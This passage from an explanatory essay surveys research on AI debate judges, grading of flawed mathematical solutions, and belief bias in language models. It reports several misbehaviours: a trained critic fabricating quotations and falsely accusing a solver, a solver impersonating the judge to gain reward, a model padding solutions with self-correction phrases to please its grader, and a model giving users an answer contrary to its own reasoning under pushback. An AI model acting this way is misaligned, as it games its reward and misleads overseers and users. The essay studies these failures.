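The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 might be due to chance (p = 0.068), but the drop for Gemma, a much smaller model, is very unlikely to be. People gained the most, but about 42% of them still chose the false statement after reading the debate.

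Carro and colleagues also gave some of the model judges a true or false belief about the topic in their instructions. Debate slightly strengthened the effect of that belief on Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate sometimes corrected a false belief, raising accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. Some of the errors therefore came from the judge's initial belief, and a better argument from the honest side might not have prevented them.

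Judges can also err by trusting a criticism they haven't checked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems whose answers a program can verify, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the judge's rate of verifying claims fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. Such a judge may accept a false criticism of an argument and then reject the answer as well.

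Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed how such criticisms develop in training. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model's verdicts serve as the rewards, to train one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was a weaker model and had to rule on whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour and the critic received the rest, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a correct answer.

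In some runs, the researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, for instance whether a number should be real or complex, but this rarely won a majority of verdicts. When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning at length, the critic fabricated quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge attend to the mathematics again and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge.

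In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem. If the solver could answer more than half the problems correctly in those runs, as it could from the start of the main experiment, most of the correct answers were losing. A limit of up to 150 words on the criticism prevented this. With the limit, debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Without a critic, accuracy declined after its peak as the solver learned tricks such as impersonating the judge.

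None of these figures measures how often judges chose wrongly because the honest side argued badly. A judge may also choose wrongly because of a prior belief, a false accusation or a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. To isolate the effect of bad arguments, researchers could take debates that the honest side had won, replace one of its arguments with a flawed one, and show the original and altered versions to different judges. The increase in wrong choices would measure how often the flawed argument led judges to reject the true answer, particularly if the honest side's other arguments were still enough to support it.

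### What to put on the ballot

Someone who runs debates to find out what is true does not have to use a tournament ballot. Three changes would help a judge avoid the fallacy fallacy, but each has a drawback.

**Separate ballots for performance and answer.** After the exchange about 10,403, the judge could record that the defender of "prime" argued better and give a separate verdict on whether the number is prime. World Schools judges already record both a winning team and a score for each speaker, but WSDC requires the scores to agree with the result, so a judge whose scores add up in favour of the losing team has to revise them. That is reasonable when both measure performance, but a judge who is looking for the truth should be free to find that one side argued better and the other was right.

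However, the second ballot takes more work. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who has found a flaw in a solution can no longer rely on its answer, and may have to solve the problem independently. That is much harder than spotting one mistake, and the debate was mainly meant to save the judge that work. Two ballots also complicate training. A model rewarded only for its answer has little reason to avoid bad arguments for right answers, but if the reward depends only on how well it argues, it can be rewarded for defending false answers. A trainer could combine the two, but would have to decide how much to reward a right answer with a bad argument.

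On a panel, each judge should probably fill in both ballots before hearing from the other judges. Carro and colleagues found no benefit from discussion among people who had already read the debate (63.0% correct before it and 62.2% after). Combining separate human votes, with more weight given to confident judges, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from five different models (58.3% correct before it and 64.3% after), so the case against discussion is weaker when the judges are likely to make different mistakes.

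**An "undetermined" option.** The judge who has seen only the failed multiplication has no good reason to choose either answer. Results from human judges suggest how useful an option to abstain would be. In the debates that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61.3% of judges' final choices were correct. Choices made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total.

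Suppose we had recorded all the less confident choices as "undetermined". Out of every 100 verdicts, about 21 would have been right, 7 wrong and 72 undetermined. Without that option, 61 would have been right and 39 wrong. If a right verdict scores 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and an undetermined one scores 0, the totals are about 20.7 − 6.9*c* with the option and 61.3 − 38.7*c* without it. The option is therefore better when *c* is more than about 1.3, meaning that a wrong verdict does at least about 30% more harm than a right one does good.

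A tournament can't allow draws because it has to determine which teams go through to the next round. Draws may also be a bad idea in training. Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, training with draws did no better than training without debate, and sometimes did worse. One possible reason is that a debater with the wrong answer can avoid losing by confusing the judge. That objection is weaker when the aim is to decide whether to act on an answer and no model is learning from the verdict.

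Debating tournaments forbid judges from considering evidence that neither side raised, so that the result depends on what the teams said. The teams also cannot answer an objection that first occurs to the judge after the debate. In a debate between AI models, the judge may know less than the debaters, and the purpose may be to correct the judge's beliefs. A judge who could overrule the debate with outside knowledge might return to a false belief, such as those Carro and colleagues gave their model judges.

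But a judge trying to find the right answer has little reason to ignore a fact that settles the question. A judge who noticed that 101 × 103 = 10,403 would be wrong to accept "prime" just because neither model had mentioned those factors. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues also suggest that judges need to do some work themselves, at least to check what a critic tells them.

Judges can compromise by using separate ballots for performance and for the answer. The performance ballot can follow the tournament rule and consider only what the debaters said. For the answer ballot, the judge can use outside evidence after showing it to both sides and letting them reply. In the debate about 10,403, the opponent would win the performance ballot for catching the bad multiplication. The judge would then show both models that 101 × 103 = 10,403 and, since neither could fault this, record "not prime"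 on the answer ballot.

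## Grading worked solutions: faulty steps and right answers

A worked solution in mathematics is an argument whose conclusion is the final answer. Its grader, like the judge of the debate about 10,403, has to reach two verdicts, an argument verdict on the working and a conclusion verdict on the answer. Anyone with a list of correct answers can reach the two verdicts separately. Without a list, graders and grading programs often estimate whether the answer is right from the quality of the steps, which can lead to the fallacy fallacy. A *step error* is a mistake in one step, whether or not it affects the final answer.

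### How a faulty solution reaches the right answer

Suppose an exam asks for the area of a rectangle that is 14 cm long and has a perimeter of 34 cm. Half the perimeter is 17, so the width is 3 cm and the area is 42 cm². Four students answer 42, and each has made a mistake:

- Anna finds the width and the area correctly, but she also writes that the diagonal is √215 cm. It is √205. She never uses the diagonal.
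- Ben writes that half of 34 is 16 and that 16 − 14 = 3. His two errors cancel, and he multiplies 14 by 3.
- Chloe writes that the width looks like 3, so the area is 14 × 3 = 42. She could have justified her guess by checking that 2 × (14 + 3) = 34, but she didn't.
- Dev remembers the answer from a past paper. To have something to show, he writes that 34 − 28 = 8, that half of 8 is 4, and that 14 × 4 = 42.

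Dev's written steps did not produce his answer. His work and Ben's both contain two false lines and end at 42, so a grader can't easily tell whether an answer came from luck or memory.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected right answers with unsound reasoning from a small language model whose training had rewarded only right final answers. They sorted the flaws into six patterns. In one, the *miracle step*, the model writes several confused lines and then the correct expression, with no derivation. The researchers made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 leading candidates. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% of those with other flaws. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers from its training data. But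 allowing 64 candidates makes the test lenient, and it can't show that the model used a memorised answer in any particular solution.

Many of the other flaws were gaps in the reasoning. The most common, accounting for 34 of the 131 recorded flaws, was performing an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. If x turns out to be 2, the division was valid. Another 15 flaws were mistakes that did not affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of x.

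### How often it happens

The rates depend on what the researchers count as an error. ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, asks a model to find only the earliest wrong step in a solution, which avoids having to decide whether a later step that follows correctly from the mistake is also wrong. Newer studies have judged every step.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, examined solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. They counted an answer as right if it matched the reference answer, and the reasoning as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it, with no gaps or guesses. Mathematics graduate students graded the solutions, and each judgment went through three rounds of review. The models gave 117 right answers, but only 58 of them came with sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical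 Olympiad, they gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, and reported results for 997. They also compared the answers with a reference, but used a language model to judge the steps. Of the 388 solutions with right answers, 194 had at least one step that the judge considered wrong.

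In both studies, then, about half of the right answers came with faulty reasoning. But a grader who has just found a flaw needs a different figure, the share of flawed solutions that have right answers. It can be worked out from the published counts:

| | Guo and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all solutions | 29 of 146 (20%) | 609 of 997 (61%) |
| Right answers among flawed solutions | 59 of 88 (67%) | 194 of 785 (25%) |
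| Right answers among solutions with no flaw found | 58 of 58 (100%) | 194 of 212 (92%) |

Rejecting the final answer of every flawed solution would have been a mistake two times out of three in the first study. It would have been correct three times out of four in the second, but mainly because the model's answers were usually wrong anyway.

The flaws were about equally informative in both. They appeared in half of the solutions with right answers and in nearly all of those with wrong ones, so finding a flaw roughly doubled the odds that the answer was wrong. That raised the probability of a wrong answer from 20% to 33% in one study and from 61% to 75% in the other. A flaw is evidence against the answer here because flawless reasoning would have guaranteed that the answer was right, and the flaw rules that out. But it is weak evidence, and a solver who is usually right will probably still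 be right after it. (The 18 solutions with wrong answers and no flagged step show that the data also contain mistakes. Either the judge missed an error, or something was wrong with the reference answer or with how the researchers read the model's answer.)

Stronger models also reach right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions, chosen because the small model had solved each at least once but never soundly. Reviewers found unsound reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the researchers chose the questions this way, these figures are weak evidence about ordinary questions.

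### Errors that the answer never uses

Reasoning models write long traces in which they try approaches, abandon some and check their own work. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided such traces into steps of a sentence or less. One language model linked each step to the earlier steps it relied on, and another judged whether each piece of reasoning was logically correct. The researchers analysed errors on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They call an error *unused* if no final answer relies on it, *neglected* if a right answer relies on it, and *faithful* if a wrong answer relies on it.

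For three reasoning models, they report that 79.6% of errors were unused, 6.0% neglected and 14.4% faithful, and that 32.8% of the errors connected to an answer led to a right one. The last figure seems to conflict with the others, because 6.0 / (6.0 + 14.4) is 29.4%. They differ because each published figure matches a plain average of six percentages, one for each model on each set of problems, and an average of ratios is not usually the ratio of the averages. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8% unused, 6.0% neglected and 11.2% faithful. Of the 1,403 connected errors, 489 led to a right answer, which is 34.9%. All three calculations put the share of connected errors that led to a right answer at roughly a third.

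But that third depends heavily on which model is used to identify the links. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces with GPT-5.1 as the annotator instead of Google's Gemini models. The unused share barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. The neglected share rose from 3.7% to 9.2% and the faithful share fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, so the proportion of connected errors that led to a right answer rose from about a third to about nine-tenths. The finding that most errors go unused is therefore much more reliable than any figure for what happens to the rest.

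Most unused errors also differ from Anna's error about the diagonal, which she never corrected. The researchers checked 30 of them by hand. In 40% of cases the model had switched to another approach, and in 33% it had corrected the mistake. Another 10% followed from an assumption that the model later rejected, and 7% were irrelevant facts. In the remaining 10%, the answer did rely on the error, and the annotator had missed the link.

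Some apparent errors are deliberate. A proof by contradiction assumes something false to show that it leads to an absurdity, so a checker that flags the assumption mistakes a good argument for a bad one. Lee and colleagues found 161 instances of this pattern. They also reviewed 153 steps that their judge had flagged and concluded that 30 were not errors.

An error matters more in a solution that goes straight to its answer. Qwen2.5-32B, a model without training in long reasoning, made 83 errors on AIME, and 52 of them contributed to a wrong answer.

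### Scoring a solution by its steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, usually with an estimated probability that the step is correct. To compare whole solutions, people combine each solution's step scores into one, commonly by taking the lowest score or multiplying all of them together.

Suppose solution A has nine steps scored 0.99 and one scored 0.10, while solution B has ten steps scored 0.90:

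| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Product without A's weak step | 0.91 | 0.35 |

B wins under either rule. But if A's weak step is a stray remark about a diagonal, A's answer depends only on the nine strong steps, and A is a much better choice.

If steps go wrong independently, the product of their scores estimates the probability that every step is right. Guo and colleagues use an all-or-nothing version, in which each step gets 1 or 0 and a single 0 fails the solution. This rule is correct for judging a proof but not for judging an answer, which can be right despite a faulty step. The product is only a lower limit on the probability that the answer is right, and treating a low limit as a low probability is a numerical form of the fallacy fallacy.

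The limit also falls as solutions get longer. QwQ-32B's traces on AIME averaged 456 steps. If each step had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 1%, even if the final answer were correct. Lee and colleagues expect step scores alone to be a poor way to choose among reasoning traces. They also say that one of the best process reward models is unsuited to such traces. Between 24% and 51% of the errors it reported were in sentences that stated a plan or commented on earlier work, and under Lee and colleagues' definitions such sentences cannot be wrong.

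A better method would start at the answer, trace which steps it relies on, and score only those. But this is expensive and imperfect. Lee and colleagues spent about $2,600 on annotating 1,260 traces, or about $2 each. Their best annotator had an F1 score of 0.65 out of 1 when compared with links drawn by people. F1 accounts for both missed links and false ones. A missed link could make a step with a fatal error look unused, so the error would go unscored.

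The written links may also differ from how the model reached its answer. Lee and colleagues hid one step at a time from two models and measured how much this changed the models' predictions of later steps. Using these measurements to identify the written links worked hardly better than guessing that each step relied on the ones just before it. A grader can base the argument verdict on the written links, because they show what the solution offers in support of its answer. They are a less reliable guide to whether the answer is right, since a model may have reached it the way Dev did.

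### Voting with flagged samples

People often sample several solutions from a language model and take the most common answer. Suppose that five of eight samples answer 42 and three answer 40, and that a checker flags three of the solutions that reach 42 as faulty and none of those that reach 40.

| What to do with a flagged sample | Votes for 42 | Votes for 40 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | 5 | 3 | 42 |
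| Drop the sample | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| Count it as a vote against its answer | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 | 40 |

The right choice depends on how often flagged samples are correct. Let *a* be the share of samples of a given kind, flagged or unflagged, that are correct, and suppose the incorrect ones spread evenly over *m* possible wrong answers. If 42 is correct, a sample says 42 with probability *a*. If 40 is correct, it says 42 with probability (1 − *a*)/*m*. The likelihood ratio of a sample that says 42 is therefore

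*am* / (1 − *a*).

Ignoring flags is right if flagged samples are as accurate as unflagged ones. Dropping flagged samples is right if their ratio is 1, which means they carry no information. A flagged sample is evidence against its own answer only if its ratio is below 1, and it should count as a full negative vote only if its ratio is as far below 1 as an unflagged sample's is above 1.

With the rates from Xie and colleagues' solutions, the ratio is 0.33*m* for a flagged sample and 10.8*m* for an unflagged one. The two unflagged votes for 42 cancel two of the votes for 40, which leaves three flagged votes for 42 against one unflagged vote for 40. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the samples are independent, the result is:

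| Possible wrong answers (*m*) | Ratio of one flagged vote for 42 | Better-supported answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 40, by 305 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 40, by 34 to 1 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 42, by 1.3 to 1 |

When only two answers are possible, a flawed solution that gives 42 is evidence against 42. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, it is almost no evidence either way. When there are twenty possible wrong answers, three flawed solutions are unlikely to agree on the same one by chance, so their agreement is good evidence for their answer even though each is probably wrong. If flagged solutions were as accurate as those in Guo and colleagues' study, where 67% were right, they would be evidence for their answer even when only two answers are possible.

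These calculations overrate large groups, because samples from one model often repeat the same mistake, so wrong answers cluster as if *m* were small. The rates may not transfer either. Xie and colleagues drew their solutions from many problems, so a flag partly indicates that a problem is hard, and here the problem is equally hard for all eight samples. Whoever chooses the voting rule should compare how often flagged and unflagged samples for the same problem are right.

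Another approach is to drop faulty steps and keep the rest of each solution. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated five solutions to each problem and removed the steps whose vocabulary differed most from what the five had in common. They merged the remaining steps into a graph, kept the connections with enough support, and had a model write a new solution from it. This usually gave more accurate answers than the methods they compared it with. However, relying on agreement can keep an error that all five solutions share, or discard a crucial idea that appears in only one.

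### What to reward in training

Trainers have good reason to penalise faulty steps even when the answer is right. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so rewarding every right answer encourages Chloe's guess as much as Anna's calculation. A guess that worked once may fail on the next problem. Mang and colleagues argue that rewarding only answers reinforces shortcuts such as miracle steps.

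As an alternative to rewarding answers alone, they trained a model with a reward that scored the whole solution against criteria written for each problem and penalised unjustified leaps. They gave the models 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME. The model rewarded for answers alone produced at least one solution with a right answer and sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems. With the new reward, the model did so for 62.6%, and miracle steps became 71% less common.

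A trainer can withhold a reward from Chloe's solution without committing the fallacy fallacy, provided nobody records 42 as the wrong answer. The trainer is deciding which method to encourage, and an unsupported guess is a poor method whatever answer it gives. But a single score for a whole solution doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. In Xie and colleagues' sample, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. A reward based only on the answer encourages those wrong steps and discourages those right ones.

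Xie and colleagues therefore gave each solution a reward for its answer and each step a separate adjustment. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3% on six mathematics benchmarks after training with a strong method that rewarded only answers, 69.0% with one quality score per solution, and 72.5% with a score for each step. Keeping the answer reward separate from the step scores accounted for only about half a point of the improvement, so most of it came from judging the steps individually.

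Rewarding good working can also teach a model to make its working look careful. The model averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases per AIME 2025 solution before training, 25.4 after training with a single quality score, and 14.8 after training with step scores. The judge gave credit for visible checking, and the model learned to produce more of it.

### Marks for method and marks for answers

School examiners have long had to give credit for good work after a mistake. Under many mark schemes, students earn some marks for a correct method and others for correct values. They may also earn *follow-through* marks for working correctly from an earlier wrong value.

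A mark scheme for the rectangle problem might give one mark each for using a correct method to find the width, reaching the right width by correct working, and multiplying length by width, plus a follow-through mark for an area that agrees with the student's own width. Suppose a fifth student, Ella, writes that half of 34 is 18, so the width is 4 and the area is 56.

| Student | Width method | Width | Area method | Area (follow-through) | Total | Final answer |
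|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Right |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Right |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Right |
| Ella | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Wrong |

Ella deserves more marks than Chloe, although Ella's answer is wrong and Chloe's is right. Ben and Ella get the same total with different answers, so the total doesn't show whether an answer is right, and the examiner has to record that in a separate column. The follow-through mark also distinguishes Ben from Dev. Ben's area agrees with his width of 3, but Dev's doesn't agree with his width of 4, which suggests that Dev's answer came from somewhere else.

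Examiners usually stop awarding follow-through marks when a mistake makes the rest of the question much easier or turns it into a different question. Judging when that has happened takes experience.

Language models are not yet good at such judgments. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to grade 224 answers by high-school students to 14 problems, using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best model's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 26.3% of the answers, and the worst model's on 48.7%. When a second person regraded 50 answers, no score differed by that much. All four models graded solutions written by other language models better, so tests on machine-written work may overstate how well they would grade students' work.

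In one case, a student had replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x when the correct replacement is sin 2x. The expert gave 2 marks out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro also identified the mistake but gave 11, because it awarded follow-through marks for most of the later work. Some leniency is understandable, since both expressions are zero at x = 0 and repeat at the same interval, so the mistake did not affect every part of the question. But the question also asked for a proof about the original function, and the student had worked on a different function.

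Another student found the correct area of a triangle without showing how he had obtained the side lengths or why the triangle was the only possible one. The expert gave 9 out of 14. Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that the student's mention of the law of cosines implied he had done the missing algebra. Gemini thus inferred good reasoning from a right answer, which is the contrapositive of the fallacy fallacy. Mao and colleagues give this as an example and don't measure how often a right answer makes model graders too lenient. They classified the 64 answers on which Gemini's mark was at least two points off. In the largest group, of 26 answers, the disagreement was over how severely to penalise a mistake, often because Gemini gave follow-through marks too freely.

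Ling and colleagues tested whether models find errors more accurately when given the right answer. They gave four models solutions containing several kinds of error, with and without the right answer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, including the answer made no significant difference, and in the other the difference was tiny. This does not rule out leniency towards students who reach the right answer, because the test measured how well the models found errors and not how many marks they deducted.

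Changing the instructions did little to improve the marks. Mao and colleagues told Gemini to continue a student's unclear or incomplete reasoning in the student's own direction before scoring it. The share of scores that were off by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 33.9%, and an instruction to verify the work separately raised it to 34.8%. The first instruction went further than an examiner's follow-through rule. Under that rule, Ella gets credit for multiplying 14 by 4 because she wrote it down, but none for a step the grader has to imagine.

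## How language models treat conclusions that are badly argued for

When Gemini gave full marks for a right answer with half the argument missing, it made a mistake that people also make. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) describes a 1983 study in which Jonathan Evans and colleagues reported that people often judge an invalid argument valid when its conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. The most influential explanation is that people judge both by fast intuition and by slower analysis, and that believability sways their intuition. A broader term, *content effect*, refers to the influence of a conclusion's believability on judgments of validity, whether by people or machines.

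Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The fallacy fallacy is the reverse mistake, rejecting a conclusion because an argument for it is flawed. A language model that doesn't clearly separate its judgment of the argument from its judgment of the conclusion might make both mistakes. The best evidence on how models represent these two judgments comes from Bertolazzi and colleagues.

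### Valid arguments with false conclusions

They tested models on 1,280 *syllogisms*, which are arguments with two premises that link three terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. There are 64 possible pairs of premises, and 27 of them yield a valid conclusion. With ten sets of terms, this gave 640 syllogisms with true conclusions and 640 with false ones. The models had to say whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The table shows one example of each kind and how often Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, judged arguments of that kind correctly:

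| Example | Valid? | Conclusion | Correct without written reasoning | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines. | Yes | True | 100% | 98.7% |
| All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats. | Yes | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines. | No | True | 67.5% | 86.7% |
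| All dogs are labradors; some labradors are not canines; so no dogs are canines. | No | False | 98.0% | 100% |

To measure the content effect, let A be the model's accuracy on one kind of syllogism. Then

CE = ½ [A(valid, true) − A(valid, false) + A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true)].

A score of 0 means that the conclusion's truth does not affect the model's accuracy, and 1 means that it completely determines the verdict. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B scored ½ (1.000 − 0.609 + 0.980 − 0.675), or 0.348. When it reasoned step by step before answering, its score fell to about 0.095.

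The model made two kinds of mistake. It accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions, as if a true conclusion guaranteed a good argument. That rule is the contrapositive of the fallacy fallacy. It also rejected 39% of the valid arguments with false conclusions. That would have been correct if the question had been about soundness, because a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. But the instructions asked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises. (One of two alternative wordings did mention "logical soundness", apparently in the everyday sense. Averaged over all three wordings, the content effect was still 0.341.)

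Without written reasoning, all ten models showed a content effect, from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B. With written reasoning, the scores ranged from −0.006 to 0.147. Qwen3-32B's score was already low and hardly changed.

These models had all been trained to follow instructions, which avoids an objection to some earlier work on content effects. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that a *base model* has only learned to predict how a text continues. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model that gives a wrong answer may be imitating a textbook rather than trying to answer correctly. Chan and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume a bias found in base models will also appear in models trained to follow instructions.

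### One direction for "valid" and "true"

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations just before the model answered "valid" or "invalid". For each layer, they averaged the activations that preceded each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

validity vector = average before "valid" − average before "invalid".

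Adding this *steering vector* to the activations pushes the model towards answering "valid", and subtracting it pushes the model towards "invalid". A second vector was made in the same way from single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", that the model had judged true or false. In the late layers, each vector could reverse almost every answer on its own task.

The two vectors also point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models that the researchers studied most closely. As a check, the researchers also compared the validity vector with one for whether a request is harmless and one for whether one category includes another. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap between "valid" and "true" is not just a general preference for favourable answers.

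Bertolazzi and colleagues then used each vector on the other task. Adding or subtracting the truth vector changed the models' answers about validity, and doing the same with the validity vector changed their answers about whether statements were true. In nine of the ten models, the swapped vectors could reverse more than three-quarters of the answers when applied to at least one layer, while in the smallest Qwen3 model they reversed about half.

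The result closest to the fallacy fallacy is that pushing a model's activations along the validity vector towards "invalid" could make it call a true statement false. But the researchers altered the activations directly, and the statements came without any argument. The experiment therefore shows that open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters represent validity and truth in overlapping ways, but not that a model will call a conclusion false after reading that an argument for it is bad.

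Another reason for caution is that written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect but barely changed how similar the two vectors were. A model can apparently have the overlap and still reach the right verdict if it works through the argument. The overlap still seems to matter, because across 57 combinations of model and instructions, an extra 0.1 of similarity went with a content effect about 0.06 higher, after allowing for whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

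Changing a model's activations can also separate its judgments of validity and truth without retraining. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activations during the validity task, subtracted the average during the truth task, and added 1.5 times the difference to one layer. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%. They chose the best combination from several strengths and many layers, so the improvement might be smaller on new problems.

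They suspect the overlap comes from the training data. Most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, so the data contains few valid arguments for false conclusions. They have not tested this. If they are right, the models have learned a real pattern in how people write and apply it where it doesn't hold.

### Giving up a correct answer under criticism

A model might show the fallacy fallacy more directly by changing a correct answer after receiving criticism of its reasoning. Researchers have worried about a similar problem since at least 2023, when Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their own reasoning without outside feedback did not improve it and often made it worse.

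Part of the trouble was that models were poor at checking reasoning. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could tell if single steps of reasoning were correct. GPT-4 was right 87.7% of the time, while most other models scored between 60% and 80%. Guessing would score 50%.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, studied what happened after a reviewer criticized a model's solution. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. A reviewer that was not given the correct answers then accepted or rejected each solution and wrote a critique. The solver could revise each rejected solution once. The reviewer was the same model, a model from another developer (gpt-oss-20b), or a much weaker model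 (Llama-3.1-8B).

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

When the model reviewed its own work, it rejected 59 answers, 18 of which were right. Assuming that a rejected answer was wrong would therefore have been a mistake 31% of the time. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, it would have been a mistake for one of 28 rejected answers.

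The solver kept 15 of those 18 right answers and changed three, which became wrong because each problem has only one right answer. Tanveer attributes the small number of losses to the solver's tendency not to revise its answers. He points out that if the solver had changed all 18, it would have done worse than with no reviewer. The total would have been 52 − 18 + 9, or 43.

After its own reviews, the solver changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers it had rejected (78%), but only 17% of the right ones. A general reluctance to change answers doesn't explain this difference, because a solver that ignored criticism would have kept both at similar rates. More likely, it often worked through the problem again and got the same right number. If so, it responded as a good reasoner should, by treating the criticism as a reason to check the answer but not as a reason to think it false.

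Some of the 18 rejections may not have been mistakes. The reviewer had to accept or reject a whole solution, so it could not mark the answer as right but the working as faulty, which may have been the correct verdict for some of these solutions. It also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so it may have rejected some for lacking steps that Tanveer had cut. He describes the work as a pilot, and the improvement from 52 to 58 could be due to chance (p = 0.146).

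A model can also reach the right answer when its reasoning contains a mistake. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recovered from errors researchers had inserted into their reasoning and answered correctly without mentioning the errors.

Language models can abandon a correct answer even when the criticism identifies no fault in it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested models with eight rounds of pushback after their first answer. The challenges included "Are you sure?", emotional appeals, claims that experts disagreed, and suggestions of a wrong answer, but no new evidence. On 700 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B switched from a right answer to a wrong one at a rate of 12.0% with its reasoning mode on and 30.1% with it off.

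The researchers then compared the model's reasoning with its answer the first time it switched. In 50.7% of these cases, the reasoning still reached the right conclusion. In one case, after a single "Are you sure?", the model again worked out that the answer to an anatomy question was C and wrote "The answer is C" in its reasoning, but gave the user D. A different model, GPT-4o, checked a sample of the labels behind this finding. It agreed with 86% and explicitly disagreed with 1%. For most of the rest, it could not determine what the reasoning had concluded.

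Such a switch is not the fallacy fallacy, because the user did not find a flaw in the argument and the model had not given the argument up. A researcher who counted only changed answers couldn't tell this case from one in which the model rejected its conclusion because it had come to doubt its reasoning. Reading the reasoning helps, but it isn't a reliable way to tell them apart. When Li and colleagues made the model match its answer to its reasoning, accuracy fell on both sets of multiple-choice questions. They think it fell because, under pressure, the reasoning mentioned the user's suggested answer as well as the right one.

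### "Refuted" and "not enough information"

Fact-checking models judge other people's claims, often from documents that don't settle whether the claims are true. They commonly choose between three labels: *supported*, *refuted* and *not enough information*. The labels describe how a claim relates to the evidence the model has, so *not enough information* corresponds to the conclusion verdict "undetermined".

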